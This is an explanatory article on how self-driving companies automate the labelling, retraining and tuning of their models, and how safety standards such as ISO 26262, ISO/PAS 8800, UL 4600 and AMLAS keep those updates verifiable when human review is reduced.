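# Automated labelling, retraining and tuning in self-driving pipelines: keeping model updates verifiable without human review

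## How an automated self-driving data pipeline works

Self-driving software learns much of its behaviour from recorded driving. The company that develops it logs what its vehicles sense and do, turns those logs into training examples, trains new models on them, adjusts their settings, tests the result and installs it across the fleet. Most of this work happens in a data centre rather than on the vehicle, in what engineers call the offboard pipeline. People used to do much of it by hand, drawing boxes around cars in camera images, trying settings one after another, and comparing candidate models before picking one. Software now does many of these jobs, and in some pipelines no person looks at individual labels or chooses between models. This saves a lot of labour, but it also removes the people who might have noticed a wrong label or a new model that had got worse at something, so the company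 needs other ways to detect these problems.

### Perception, prediction and planning

Engineers usually split the driving task into perception, prediction and planning, as does *Behind the Innovation* (2024), from the robotaxi company Waymo. Perception uses camera images, radar returns and laser measurements from lidar sensors to list the objects around the vehicle, such as a van 20 metres ahead or a pedestrian at the kerb, with the position and speed of each. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning then picks a path and a speed for the vehicle. Errors in one stage can cause errors in the next. If perception places a cyclist a metre too far to the right, prediction starts from the wrong position and planning may leave the cyclist too little room.

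Some companies combine these stages. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" neural networks that take in raw sensor data and put out steering commands directly. These networks still need training examples, but each example is a stretch of good driving rather than an object labelled with a box.

### Labels, training and held-out data

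A model here is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called parameters. It turns an input, such as a cyclist's recent movements, into an output, such as a prediction of where the cyclist will be in three seconds. Training sets the parameters. A program gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across the whole collection of examples, usually many times.

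A label is the right answer attached to an example, such as a box around an object, a future path, or a judgement on whether the car drove well. An auto-label is a label made by software, called an auto-labeller, instead of by a person. The auto-labeller is often a larger model than the one on the car, and it works on a finished recording, so it can also use what happened after the moment it is labelling.

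Hyperparameters are settings that training does not change. The standard example is the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model's parameters. A person or a program has to choose the hyperparameters, typically by trying several values and comparing scores.

A model can score well on its training examples by memorising them, so engineers keep part of the data, called the held-out set, out of both training and tuning and use it only to test the model. This helps detect memorising but not bad labels. If the held-out labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels, a model that has learned those mistakes will still score well.

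### Baidu's Apollo pipeline, step by step

*Data Driven Prediction Architecture for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) describes the pipeline that produced the prediction models for Apollo, the self-driving platform run by the Chinese search and technology company Baidu. The models are now outdated, but the sequence of steps is still a good overview of the subject. Traffic rules and driving habits differ between areas, so a prediction model that works in one town needs adapting for another. Baidu wanted to avoid having engineers redo that work by hand every time.

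Take a van that approaches a junction at ten o'clock, with an Apollo car nearby.

First, the software on the car combines its perception output with the car's estimated position, feeds the result to the prediction models, and saves it to a database for later training and evaluation.

Annotation comes next, in the data centre. To label what the van was about to do at ten o'clock, the annotation software reads ahead in the log, where the next three seconds show whether it turned. The software combines this with the map and the traffic rules, and attaches the outcome to the earlier moment as a label: the van's future positions, the lanes it followed, or the exit it took. No one has to draw labels by hand because, unusually among driving tasks, the outcome to be predicted appears later in the recording. However, the future positions are those estimated by Apollo's own perception software, so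 if it misplaced the van, the label will contain the same error.

Feature extraction then turns the log into model inputs and files each by test drive, road user and moment. For Apollo's main vehicle model, the input is a small picture, 400 by 400 pixels, of a 40-metre square of road, so each pixel is ten centimetres across. The van appears in red and other road users in yellow, with darker marks showing where they have just been. The software can draw this picture around any vehicle in the log, not just the Apollo car, so a single drive yields examples for all the surrounding traffic.

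One neural network reads the picture, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type suited to sequences, reads the van's past movement. Together they predict 30 future positions, one every tenth of a second for three seconds. The basic version of the model is trained to minimise the squared distance between these positions and the labelled ones. Another version also estimates how uncertain each position is. The training data came from 1,000 hours of driving by Lincoln MKZ cars with a roof lidar.

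An automatic tuning step applies only to lower-priority vehicles. For these, the model predicts an intention, such as a lane or an exit, and a separate program draws the path. The tuner sets the cost weights that program uses to rank candidate paths.

Evaluation closes the sequence. Software compares the predicted paths with the paths in the log and computes two scores.

### What the displacement errors measure

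Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and the actual position over all the moments in the prediction. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last moment only. If $\hat{p}_t$ is the predicted position at moment $t$, $p_t$ the actual one and $T$ the number of moments, then

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{p}_T - p_T\rVert$$

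Suppose a prediction for the van is off by 0.2 metres after one second, 0.6 metres after two and 1.6 metres after three. If only those three moments are counted, the ADE is 2.4 divided by 3, or 0.8 metres, and the FDE is 1.6 metres. The FDE is usually larger because errors grow with time. For a whole data set, the software averages the scores over all predictions.

Both numbers take little compute and need no human judgement, so they suit an automated pipeline. But they count a metre of error the same whatever its effect on driving. An error of 0.8 metres along the lane slightly changes the gap to the vehicle in front, while the same error sideways may determine whether a cyclist is in the car's path. Averaging also hides rare large misses. If 99 out of 100 predictions miss by 0.70 metres and one misses by 7.70 metres, the average is 0.77 metres, which gives no sign of the large miss that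 could have mattered.

### Apollo's results

As it happens, 0.77 metres is the headline result. Xu and colleagues reported these errors at three seconds for two Californian cities:

| Model | Sunnyvale ADE | Sunnyvale FDE | San Mateo ADE | San Mateo FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM alone | 1.33 m | 3.34 m | 1.35 m | 3.41 m |
| LSTM with the map picture | 0.77 m | 1.85 m | 0.79 m | 1.91 m |
| The same, with uncertainty | 0.79 m | 1.93 m | 0.80 m | 1.98 m |

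The picture of the surroundings cut the average error by about two fifths, and scores were nearly identical in the two cities. Errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 metres depending on the manoeuvre (going straight, turning left or right, changing lane). On Apollo's data, a rival model from Uber's self-driving group scored 0.97 metres. That group had reported 0.71 metres on its own internal data. Xu and colleagues call their result similar to that, but the two figures come from different roads and recordings, so they are weak evidence of which model was better.

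The evidence that the pipeline moves easily between places is weaker than the table suggests. Sunnyvale and San Mateo are in the same part of California. Baidu also ran the system in China. Its engineers write that they validated it in both countries, but they withheld those figures for commercial reasons. The published scores also cover only three seconds of prediction, while on the car a simple motion model extends the prediction to up to eight seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 70 metres in those extra five seconds.

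The claimed 400% gain in efficiency applies only to the tuning step. It compares automatic with manual tuning when Baidu deployed the system in a new area. Xu and colleagues write "up to 400%" in one place and "roughly 400%" in another, and they never define efficiency, which could mean engineer hours, calendar days or the number of settings tried. The figure does little more than make it plausible that automation saved a lot of work.

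None of these numbers measures safety. The paper gives no count of collisions, near misses, hard braking or takeovers by a test driver, in simulation or on the road. A lower displacement error should help a planner, but how much depends on which errors shrank, which an average cannot show.

### "Without any human intervention"

Xu and colleagues describe the pipeline as "completely automatic without any human intervention". That seems a fair description of routine operation from the log to the trained model. Once engineers have built the pipeline, it can turn a new set of logs into a new model without anyone adding or correcting labels. The description fits development less well, because the engineers redesigned the model's structure to reach the reported accuracy.

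The automation also ends well before a new model reaches the fleet. In their acknowledgements, the same engineers thank Apollo's quality assurance teams for designing validation cases in simulation and its car operations team for validating the algorithm on an autonomous vehicle, so people were involved in both steps. Elsewhere they mention "extensive" testing on and off the vehicle before deployment.

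The paper also lacks a comparison with the same model trained on labels that people had made or corrected. Xu and colleagues list among their contributions performance similar to that of a model trained with human work, but every model in their results comes from either Apollo's automatic pipeline or another company. The results therefore don't show how much accuracy, if any, Baidu lost by dropping human labels.

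Much of the confusion in phrases like this one comes from running together three different activities:

- **Label review.** A person checks whether a single label is right: whether the box fits the van, or whether the van really took the left exit.
- **Model review.** A person examines a trained model, compares it with alternatives, looks at where it fails, and decides whether it deserves further testing.
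- **Release review.** A person decides whether a fixed software version, with all its models, may go onto the fleet.

There are far more labels to review than trained models, and more trained models than releases. At ten moments a second, 1,000 hours of driving contain 36 million moments, most with several road users in view, so no company could have people check every label. A company can therefore drop almost all label review and keep full release review, in which case "no human intervention" would accurately describe its labelling but not its releases. Xu and colleagues mention no label review at Apollo in 2020. Apollo had some model review, through test cases that people designed. People also ran the vehicle tests that preceded a release, but Xu and colleagues don't say who gave the final approval or on what grounds.

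### Waymo's learning loop

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes the company's current system, which is built around a Driver (the software that drives), a Simulator, and a Critic (a model that evaluates driving). Waymo trains them in two loops. The inner loop runs entirely in simulation and uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and receives rewards or penalties for the outcome. The outer loop starts on real roads. The Critic flags driving that was less than good, software generates better alternatives for the same situations, and Waymo trains the Driver on these alternatives. Waymo then tests the retrained Driver in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the fix worked. The company deploys it only after confirming "the absence of unreasonable risk" through its safety framework.

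This goes a step beyond what Apollo did. Apollo's annotation software looked up a fact, namely where the van went. In Waymo's outer loop what the car did is precisely the thing that was wrong, so the recording does not contain the right answer and software has to produce one. The label becomes a judgement about driving, and a later moment in the log cannot settle whether it is correct. (The Driver, the Simulator and the Critic also all derive from one underlying model, which bears on how independent the Critic's verdict can be.)

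The second account, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, describes the same cycle with more detail on the data work. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, wrote it in August 2026. Waymo finds weaknesses through automated systems and feedback from riders and communities. It then extracts the relevant data, categorises it with auto-labellers, retrains its models, and validates them first in simulation and then through the safety framework. The Critic examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones. Waymo says this frees its engineers to work on the most complex cases.

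This account says explicitly that Waymo adds "expert human judgment" and safety governance to its quantitative evidence in every deployment decision, so Waymo keeps release review. It also keeps some model review, to the extent that engineers study the hard cases, though neither post says whether a person compares candidate models or Waymo simply takes the one with the best scores. On label review, neither post says whether anyone checks a sample of the auto-labels, or how often the labels are wrong. Both posts are also public arguments for Waymo's approach. Thirumalai told Axios that he wanted to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut to safe self-driving, and Waymo has little reason to discuss an auto-labeller's error rate in a post with that purpose.

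### Tesla

Tesla has automated labelling but has kept human review for years. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot/FSD Labelers Increasingly … On Autopilot* (2021) reported from an earnings call that the company's labellers were moving from labelling video themselves to checking labels made by neural networks. Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*, a May 2026 investigation, describes hundreds of workers in a Utah office who watch clips from cars running Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, mark good and bad driving, and report problems to engineers. The investigation is based on interviews with nine former labellers and a former engineer. Reuters did not view the clips, and Tesla did not answer its questions.

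These workers now do a different kind of work, judging how the car drove, which Waymo's Critic does with software. Their numbers also grew when more was at stake. According to Electrek's coverage of the Reuters findings, the Utah staff doubled to about 300 in the six months before Tesla launched its robotaxi trial in Austin in June 2025, and worked mainly on making that launch go smoothly.

Tesla's own statements cover other parts of the pipeline. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said in October 2025 that data pipelines select the most valuable training samples from the fleet and that engineers test new models in a learned simulator. Tesla's *Article 39*, a body of evidence it assembled to win approval in Europe, adds more than 793,000 miles driven by engineering vehicles in eight European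 countries and over 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six cities. That is a good deal of model review before a launch in a new region, but neither source explains who inside Tesla approves an ordinary software update or what would make them refuse one. FSD (Supervised) does require a driver who watches the road and can take over, so every release still has a human backup, which a driverless Waymo does not.

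### Momenta, Baidu today and Pony.ai

Other developers disclose less. Momenta, a Chinese supplier of driving software to carmakers, advertises on an undated page a "Closed Loop Automation" toolchain that processes, filters and labels data and helps to deploy its algorithms. The page mentions no human review of labels, models or releases. The marketing copy may simply omit a review that does take place, but the question matters because more than 1.1 million vehicles carried Momenta's systems by September 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta H1 Revenue 1.6 Billion, Up 76% YoY*. Baidu has not become more open since 2020. Pan's undated slide deck, *Reimagining Mobility*, outlines Baidu's safety framework and lists "V & V & Data Feedback Loops" (V & V is verification and validation) and governance as headings, but does not specify who reviews what.

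Pony.ai, a robotaxi company that aims to have more than 3,000 vehicles by the end of 2026, has gone furthest in describing how the human role is changing. *Pony.ai at WAIC 2026* (2026), the company's report of a July talk by its head of AI research, describes automated annotation and tagging of fleet logs. In its April announcement, *Pony.ai Launches PonyWorld 2.0, a Self-Improving Physical AI Engine for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the company says that its training system identifies situations in which it performs badly and assigns human teams to collect data on them. Engineers used to label the data and decide what to train next, but Pony.ai says they increasingly operate a training loop that the software directs.

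Some review of the model remains. With each action, the driving model outputs a structured statement of intent, for instance that it is slowing because a pedestrian seems about to cross. *The Evolution of Pony.ai’s World Model* presents these statements as a way for engineers to audit decisions and trace faults. After a failure, they can investigate whether the model missed the pedestrian, misjudged the risk, or had the right intent but executed it badly. Such an audit depends on the stated intent matching what actually drove the action, and the company gives no figures on how often it does. Pony.ai's accounts also don't describe how labels are checked or who approves a release.

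In the same article, Pony.ai makes an argument against human review that the other companies do not make openly. It says that once the software drives much better than people, human guidance "can become unreliable" and is sometimes plainly wrong. This argument has some force for judgements of driving style. A reviewer may mark down a manoeuvre only because no human driver would have chosen it, and a model trained on that verdict gets worse. The argument has much less force for a question such as whether there was a pedestrian at the kerb, which a person with the video can usually answer however well the car drives. It also gives no reason to drop release review. Release reviewers judge whether the evidence for the new version is good enough, including the evidence that it drives better than people, and they do not need to drive better than the software to do this.

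## What human review contributes to the safety argument

The people who approve a release rely partly on evidence from colleagues who checked labels or compared models earlier in the pipeline. If a company stops one of those earlier checks, its release reviewers will still receive test scores in the same format, but they will have less reason to believe them. The company therefore needs to find out which safety claims depend on a check before removing it. One established practice that helps is writing a safety case, which ties each claim to its evidence. Another is rating each piece of development software by how likely the company is to catch its errors.

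### Claim, argument and evidence

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case in a common way, as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a fact that people can trust, such as a test result. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

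Suppose a company claims that its detector misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Its evidence is a test on a held-out set with 10,000 labelled pedestrians, of whom the detector missed 600, or 6%. The company argues that the detector should do about as well on the road, because the held-out set resembles the roads the cars will use and its labels are right. The evidence that the labels are right is a record of label review, in which people checked the frames and corrected the errors they found.

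Now suppose the company had used an auto-labeller with no reviewers, and that the auto-labeller and the detector both miss another 500 pedestrians who are half hidden behind parked cars. The test still gives 6%, because it counts only labelled pedestrians. The true figure is 1,100 misses out of 10,500, or about 10.5%, which is well over the limit. The test report would not reveal this shared error. But an engineer reading the safety case could see that the claim about labels no longer had evidence to support it, and that the 7% claim depended on it.

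### How ISO 26262 rates a development tool

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for preventing hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software in road vehicles. Clause 11 of its Part 8 covers the software tools that engineers use during development. These tools never run on the vehicle, but they can put faults into software that does. Engineers rate each tool in three steps.

Tool classification begins with tool impact. *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, by Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, reduces this to two questions, whether a tool failure could put a safety-related fault into the product and whether it could cause such a fault to go undetected. If the answer to both is no, the rating is TI1. Otherwise it is TI2.

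The next rating, tool error detection, applies to the process around the tool. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials Ensuring Confidence in Your Software Tools* lists the three grades. TD1 means high confidence that the company will prevent or detect a wrong output, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers everything else.

The two ratings together give a tool confidence level (TCL), as Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* sets out:

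| Tool impact | Error detection | Confidence level | Must the company qualify the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | any | TCL1 | No |
| TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 | No |
| TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 | Yes |
| TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | Yes, with the most rigour |

The name "tool confidence level" is a little misleading, since a higher level means that the company has more to prove about the tool. Qualifying a tool means showing that it is fit for its job, for example through extensive testing or a documented record of earlier use. According to itemis' *Tool Qualification*, ISO 26262 lists four methods, and how strongly it recommends each depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) of the function under development. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains the ASIL as a grade of risk from A, the lowest, to D, the highest, with stricter development work at each step up.

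A supplier can help qualify a tool, but *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) notes that the user has full responsibility and that a qualification holds only for a specific application. A company that buys an auto-labeller with a supplier's test report still has to show that the labeller works on the company's own sensors and roads.

Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, in *ISO 26262 – Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs*, define a check as a measure that detects tool errors after they have occurred, for instance by inspecting the tool's output. One of their examples is a user who reads through a compiler's log file. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework* similarly describes a choice between verifying a tool's output by hand and using a qualified tool. So human review of labels counts as error detection,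 provided that it catches the errors.

Slotosch and colleagues also show how much depends on such checks in their analysis of a real automotive tool chain of 37 tools. With the checks already in place, 11 tools would have needed qualification. After the company added further checks and restrictions, most of them cheap, only one did. Most of these researchers work for Validas, which sells this kind of analysis, so they have a commercial interest in reporting a large saving. A company that removes a human check to save money may have to qualify a tool that didn't need it before.

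### The same auto-labeller with and without reviewers

An auto-labeller that draws boxes around pedestrians is rated TI2 for tool impact, because bad boxes in the training data can train the detector to miss people and bad boxes in the held-out set can hide those misses.

The error detection rating requires a list of what can go wrong. Wildmoser and colleagues suggest taking each part of a tool's output and applying guide words to it, such as "too many", "too few" and "wrong". For a file of pedestrian labels this gives three errors: a box with no pedestrian in it, a pedestrian with no box, and a box of the wrong size or in the wrong place. For each error the engineers take the most effective check they have, and for the whole tool they take the worst-covered error. If $E$ is the set of errors, $C(e)$ the checks that could catch error $e$, and TD the grade from 1 to 3, then

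$$\text{TD}_{\text{tool}} = \max_{e \in E}\ \min_{c \in C(e)} \text{TD}(e, c)$$

with a grade of 3 for any error that has no check at all.

If reviewers look at every frame in full, and trials with planted mistakes show that they catch nearly all errors of each kind, then every error has a TD1 check. The auto-labeller is therefore at TCL1, and the company does not have to qualify it.

If the company then ends label review without replacing it, the detection rating for all three errors drops to TD3. The auto-labeller is now at TCL3 and needs the most rigorous qualification, even though its code has not changed.

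A smaller change can have the same effect. To speed up the work, the company might show its reviewers only a close-up of each box. They would still catch empty and misplaced boxes, but they could never see a pedestrian that had no box. That one error would then be at TD3, which would put the whole tool at TCL3 even with the same reviewers. Reactive Systems applied this rule to its testing tool, Reactis, and generally puts it at TCL3 because most of its uses have at least one error at TD3.

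Qualifying an auto-labeller would be hard. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) applies clause 11 to machine-learning tools and concludes that several could be rated TCL2 or TCL3, because engineers have few other ways to detect their errors. It calls qualification "possibly troublesome" because the tools are so complex. It is often more practical to build automated checks that bring error detection back up to TD1. But these checks are also tools whose failure could let a fault through, so engineers have to rate them too. Two auto-labellers trained on the same labels are weak checks on each other. Slotosch and colleagues warn of this problem in tools that share a component, such as two compilers that use the same bought-in code to read programs.

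### What the newer standards add

ISO 26262 dates from before carmakers relied on learned models. Later documents fill some of the gaps, such as ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, explains how ISO/PAS 8800 approaches data. The specification treats a dataset much like a safety-related part, with a lifecycle of requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Engineers derive the requirements from a list of properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability.

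Abbaspour and colleagues give examples for two of these. A dataset is incomplete if it contains few obstacles at close range, or if it has no night scenes and the vehicle will drive at night. It lacks independence if neighbouring frames of one video end up in both the training and the test set. Software can check much of this by counting frames and comparing sources. Accuracy and correctness are harder to check, because finding a wrong label requires a second source for the right answer, and that source has usually been a person. ISO/PAS 8800 has a separate clause on confidence in the frameworks and tools that developers use to build AI models, so tool confidence is still a question when the tool is itself a neural network.

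ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers a different kind of hazard, in which nothing has malfunctioned. The camera and detector may both work as built and still miss a pedestrian in an unusual costume. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) summarises the process. Engineers first verify that the system copes with the hazardous scenarios they already know. They then look for scenarios they don't know, add any they find to the known ones, and estimate how likely the vehicle is to meet others. Tool confidence is mostly about catching expected kinds of error, whereas the search for unknown scenarios needs someone or something to come across the unexpected. People who look at driving data all day do some of this searching without being assigned it, and a company can easily lose it by accident when it automates their official task.

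UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires the developer to make a safety case, which is an argument that the whole product is acceptably safe, including its development tools and its upkeep after launch. It doesn't set a number of test miles or a passing score. A company may therefore replace human checks in its pipeline with automated ones, but it has to justify the change in its safety case.

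### The six stages of AMLAS

These standards leave open how to argue for one learned component. AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, divides that work into six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements fall on the learned component.
2. **Requirements.** They turn these into measurable terms, such as a maximum error in a pedestrian's position.
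3. **Data.** They specify the data they need, collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification, and check all three.
4. **Model learning.** Developers train candidate models, choose one and record their reasons.
5. **Verification.** Engineers who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on data that the developers have not seen.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the model in the full system and tests it again there.

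Each stage ends with a written argument, and together these arguments form the component's safety case. The method is iterative, so if verification fails, the team may go back to collect more data or rewrite a requirement. It focuses mainly on supervised learning, which means learning from labelled examples. It suits Waymo's inner loop less well, because there the Driver learns from rewards in simulation.

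Human review matters most in the data and model-learning stages. As evidence that labels are accurate, Hawkins and colleagues suggest agreement between several people on each label, expert checks of a sample, or data from varied sources, so that a fault in one sensor stands out against the others. Using varied sources needs no reviewer, and an automated pipeline has most to gain from it. The review method also matters. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which three retina specialists labelled images. The model's errors fell by 30% when the researchers replaced the specialists' majority vote with labels that the same three had settled by adjudication.

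Choosing a model often involves a trade-off. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, five candidates exceed the minimum accuracy for every type of object, and each is best at a different type. A person has to decide whether a little more accuracy on cyclists is worth a little less on lorries, and the answer may differ between town and country. A tuning program can apply that decision thousands of times, but only after a person has written it into the scoring rule. AMLAS requires developers to log their reasoning, and with automated tuning the log has to include the reasons for the scoring rule as well as for the selected model.

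### SMIRK: a learned component argued in full

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) lists several driving systems to which researchers have applied methods of this kind, including Baidu Apollo's trajectory prediction. The most open example is SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that Borg and colleagues built in a simulator and published with its data, code and safety case. It is a demonstrator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

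SMIRK's task is deliberately narrow. The car drives on a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 kilometres an hour, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Radar detects an object on a collision course, and a neural network then classifies the object as a pedestrian or not from the camera image. A second network rejects images that look unlike the training data. Even so, the safety argument needs all 34 documents and other items that AMLAS prescribes.

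The argument starts from two hazards, either of which could be fatal. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, although the driver can still brake. It may also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which leaves the driver almost no chance to intervene. Borg and colleagues derived numerical limits from these hazards. The network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres (the figure in the example above) and produce at most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 metres, and it must place each pedestrian to within 50 centimetres.

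SMIRK's labels were generated automatically. Scripts ran 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. Because the simulator renders each pedestrian, it can mark the exact pixels, and another script converted those into bounding boxes. A fleet on real roads has no such record, so SMIRK's labels are about as good as automatic labels can get.

People still found problems when engineers from the partner organisations formally inspected the requirements and the data specification before the main testing. Each engineer read the document alone, from an assigned point of view, and they met two weeks later to compare notes. The inspection of the requirements led to two additions, that the network must recognise pedestrians of any size and that it must recognise them whatever their appearance. Both look obvious in hindsight, but no automated test could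 have detected a violation of either until someone had written it down.

The other problem was in a label. To score a detection, Borg and colleagues divided the area where the predicted and labelled boxes overlap by the total area the two cover, and required at least 0.5. One prediction scored only 0.3, so it counted as false, although the network had found the pedestrian. After inspecting the image, they suspected that a single pixel of the pedestrian, below the visible arm, had stretched the labelled box far beyond the part anyone could see. The written rule required a box to contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that does. If their explanation is right, the label obeyed this rule and would have passed an automated check. The mistake made the network look worse than it was, which is safer than making it look better, but only a person who looked at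 the picture could tell that the label was the problem.

### Tired reviewers and unwritten requirements

There is a good case that automated checks can beat human ones. Reviewers get tired, differ in their judgments and make mistakes, so a company can't assume that label review deserves TD1. A program applies the same rule to every frame. Abbaspour and colleagues point out that human review of auto-labels is slow because the errors are unpredictable and reviewers don't know where to look. They instead use a pipeline of image models to search for likely errors. They also describe a method that compares image fingerprints to find near-copies shared between training and test sets, which no team could do by eye across millions of frames.

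The argument for human review is that a program checks only what someone has specified. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 16 practitioners and researchers about automotive perception. They found that new functions often bring expectations that no one writes down, such as how quickly a system must react, which leads to missing acceptance criteria and gaps in test coverage. Automation doesn't fix this and can make it worse, because a full set of passed checks looks reassuring even when the checks are incomplete.

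Neither argument establishes how many reviewers a company should keep. The interviews show that specifications have gaps, but not that label reviewers would notice them. In SMIRK, engineers noticed problems by reading a specification carefully and looking closely at a few pictures. A labeller checking thousands of boxes to meet a quota has little time to consider whether the rule itself is wrong. The evidence therefore favours automating most routine label review, as long as the replacement checks qualify for their rating, and spending some of the savings on experts who examine small samples and strange failures without a fixed checklist.

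### Human checks and their candidate substitutes

Before automating, a company can fill in a row like those below for every check a person now performs. The substitutes are only candidates, and each needs its own evidence that it catches the error in the second column.

| Human check | Error it caught | Claim it supported | Candidate substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label review of boxes and positions | Missing, empty, misplaced or wrongly classified boxes | The training and held-out labels are accurate | Comparison with other sensors, later frames and an independently trained auto-labeller, plus expert checks of a sample |
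| Label review of driving quality | Poor driving marked as good, or the reverse | The model learns from sound examples of driving | A critic model that experts regularly test on cases they have judged themselves |
| Inspection of requirements and data specifications | A requirement that nobody had written | The requirements cover the known hazards | None that is convincing, but the inspection is small enough to keep |
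| Review of a dataset's contents | Missing conditions, or near-copies in training and test data | The data are complete and the sets independent | Automatic counts for each condition and searches for similar images |
| Model review when choosing settings or candidates | A good average that hides a weakness on one type of object | The chosen model meets every requirement | A written scoring rule with a minimum for each type, and a log of every trial |
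| Model review of individual failures | A new kind of failure, or a faulty label or score | The test results mean what they appear to mean | Software that groups similar failures, with a person examining some from each group |
| Vehicle tests watched by engineers | Bad behaviour that appears only in the complete system | The vehicle acts safely with the new model installed | Closed-loop simulation for most cases, with some vehicle tests kept to check the simulator |
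| Release review | Missing or outdated evidence, or a risk that nobody had accepted | The remaining risk is acceptable for this use | Automatic rules that can block a release, with a person still responsible for approving it |

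## Checking labels made by machines

A label file lists only the boxes an auto-labeller drew, so a pedestrian the auto-labeller missed doesn't appear in it. Auto-labellers also put boxes in the wrong place, track the wrong vehicle and record the wrong reason for a car braking. The likely errors depend mainly on the source of the labels.

### Four sources of auto-labels

Some labels come from hindsight. Baidu's annotation software, for example, read ahead in the log to see where a van went. This works only if the software follows the same van from frame to frame. If it mixes up two vans when one passes behind the other, the label joins the start of one van's path to the end of the other's. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *DetZero*, tested tracking on the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of Waymo recordings with human-made boxes. They counted a vehicle as fully tracked if a single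 predicted track closely matched at least 80% of its human-made boxes. A standard tracker fully tracked 24% of vehicles. Their own tracker fully tracked 40%, and 58% after further software corrected the predicted boxes, so some of the failures were due to misplaced boxes rather than lost vehicles.

A larger offboard model usually produces the boxes. It tends to miss objects that left little trace in the sensor data, such as a person who is far away or half hidden. The model on the car has even less data and is likely to miss the same people.

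Labels for planning can come from recorded human driving, with the driver's path as the label. If the driver braked late, the label marks late braking as correct. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *nuReasoning* that even a good recorded path does not show all the safe alternatives, so a model that picks a different safe path will score badly.

The newest source of labels is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and outputs text. A VLM can label why a car slowed down or whether another manoeuvre would have been dangerous. It typically fails by producing a fluent explanation that doesn't fit the scene. Software has few ways to detect this because an explanation has no position or size to measure.

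### How offboard labelling uses a whole recording

Offboard software works from a finished recording, so it can combine views of an object from different moments. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes how Waymo did this with lidar, which records a cloud of points where its laser light hit a surface. As a car drives past a parked van, its lidar records the back of the van, then its side, then its front. Together, the frames show the van's whole shape, which no single frame does.

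Their system, 3D Auto Labeling (3DAL), works in four steps:

1. A detector draws a first box around every object it finds. For each frame it also uses the four frames before, and it repeats the work with the points rotated to ten different angles and combines the results.
2. A tracker links the boxes that belong to the same object.
3. For each object, the software cuts out all the lidar points in and just around its boxes, corrects for the car's own movement, and decides whether the object was parked or moving.
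4. For a parked object, a neural network merges the points from every frame and fits one box to them. For a moving object, another network refines the box frame by frame, using the points from neighbouring frames and the path of the boxes over time.

When the refining networks used an object's whole track instead of one frame, the share of well-fitting boxes rose from 78% to 82% for parked vehicles and from 81% to 86% for moving ones.

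But if the detector never finds a pedestrian, there is no track to refine. In one busy junction scene, 3DAL missed seated people and mostly hidden objects, and it drew boxes around car-shaped things that were not cars. Qi and colleagues suggest that adding camera images could fix some of these errors.

*Once Detected, Never Lost* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) addresses the missing boxes with a system called CTRL. Once CTRL finds an object in any frame, it follows the object forwards and backwards in time, fills the gaps with estimated boxes, and then corrects those boxes using the whole track. Tracking and correction together cut the share of vehicle labels with no overlapping prediction from 2.05% to 0.48%, and the share of pedestrian labels from 2.21% to 0.53%.

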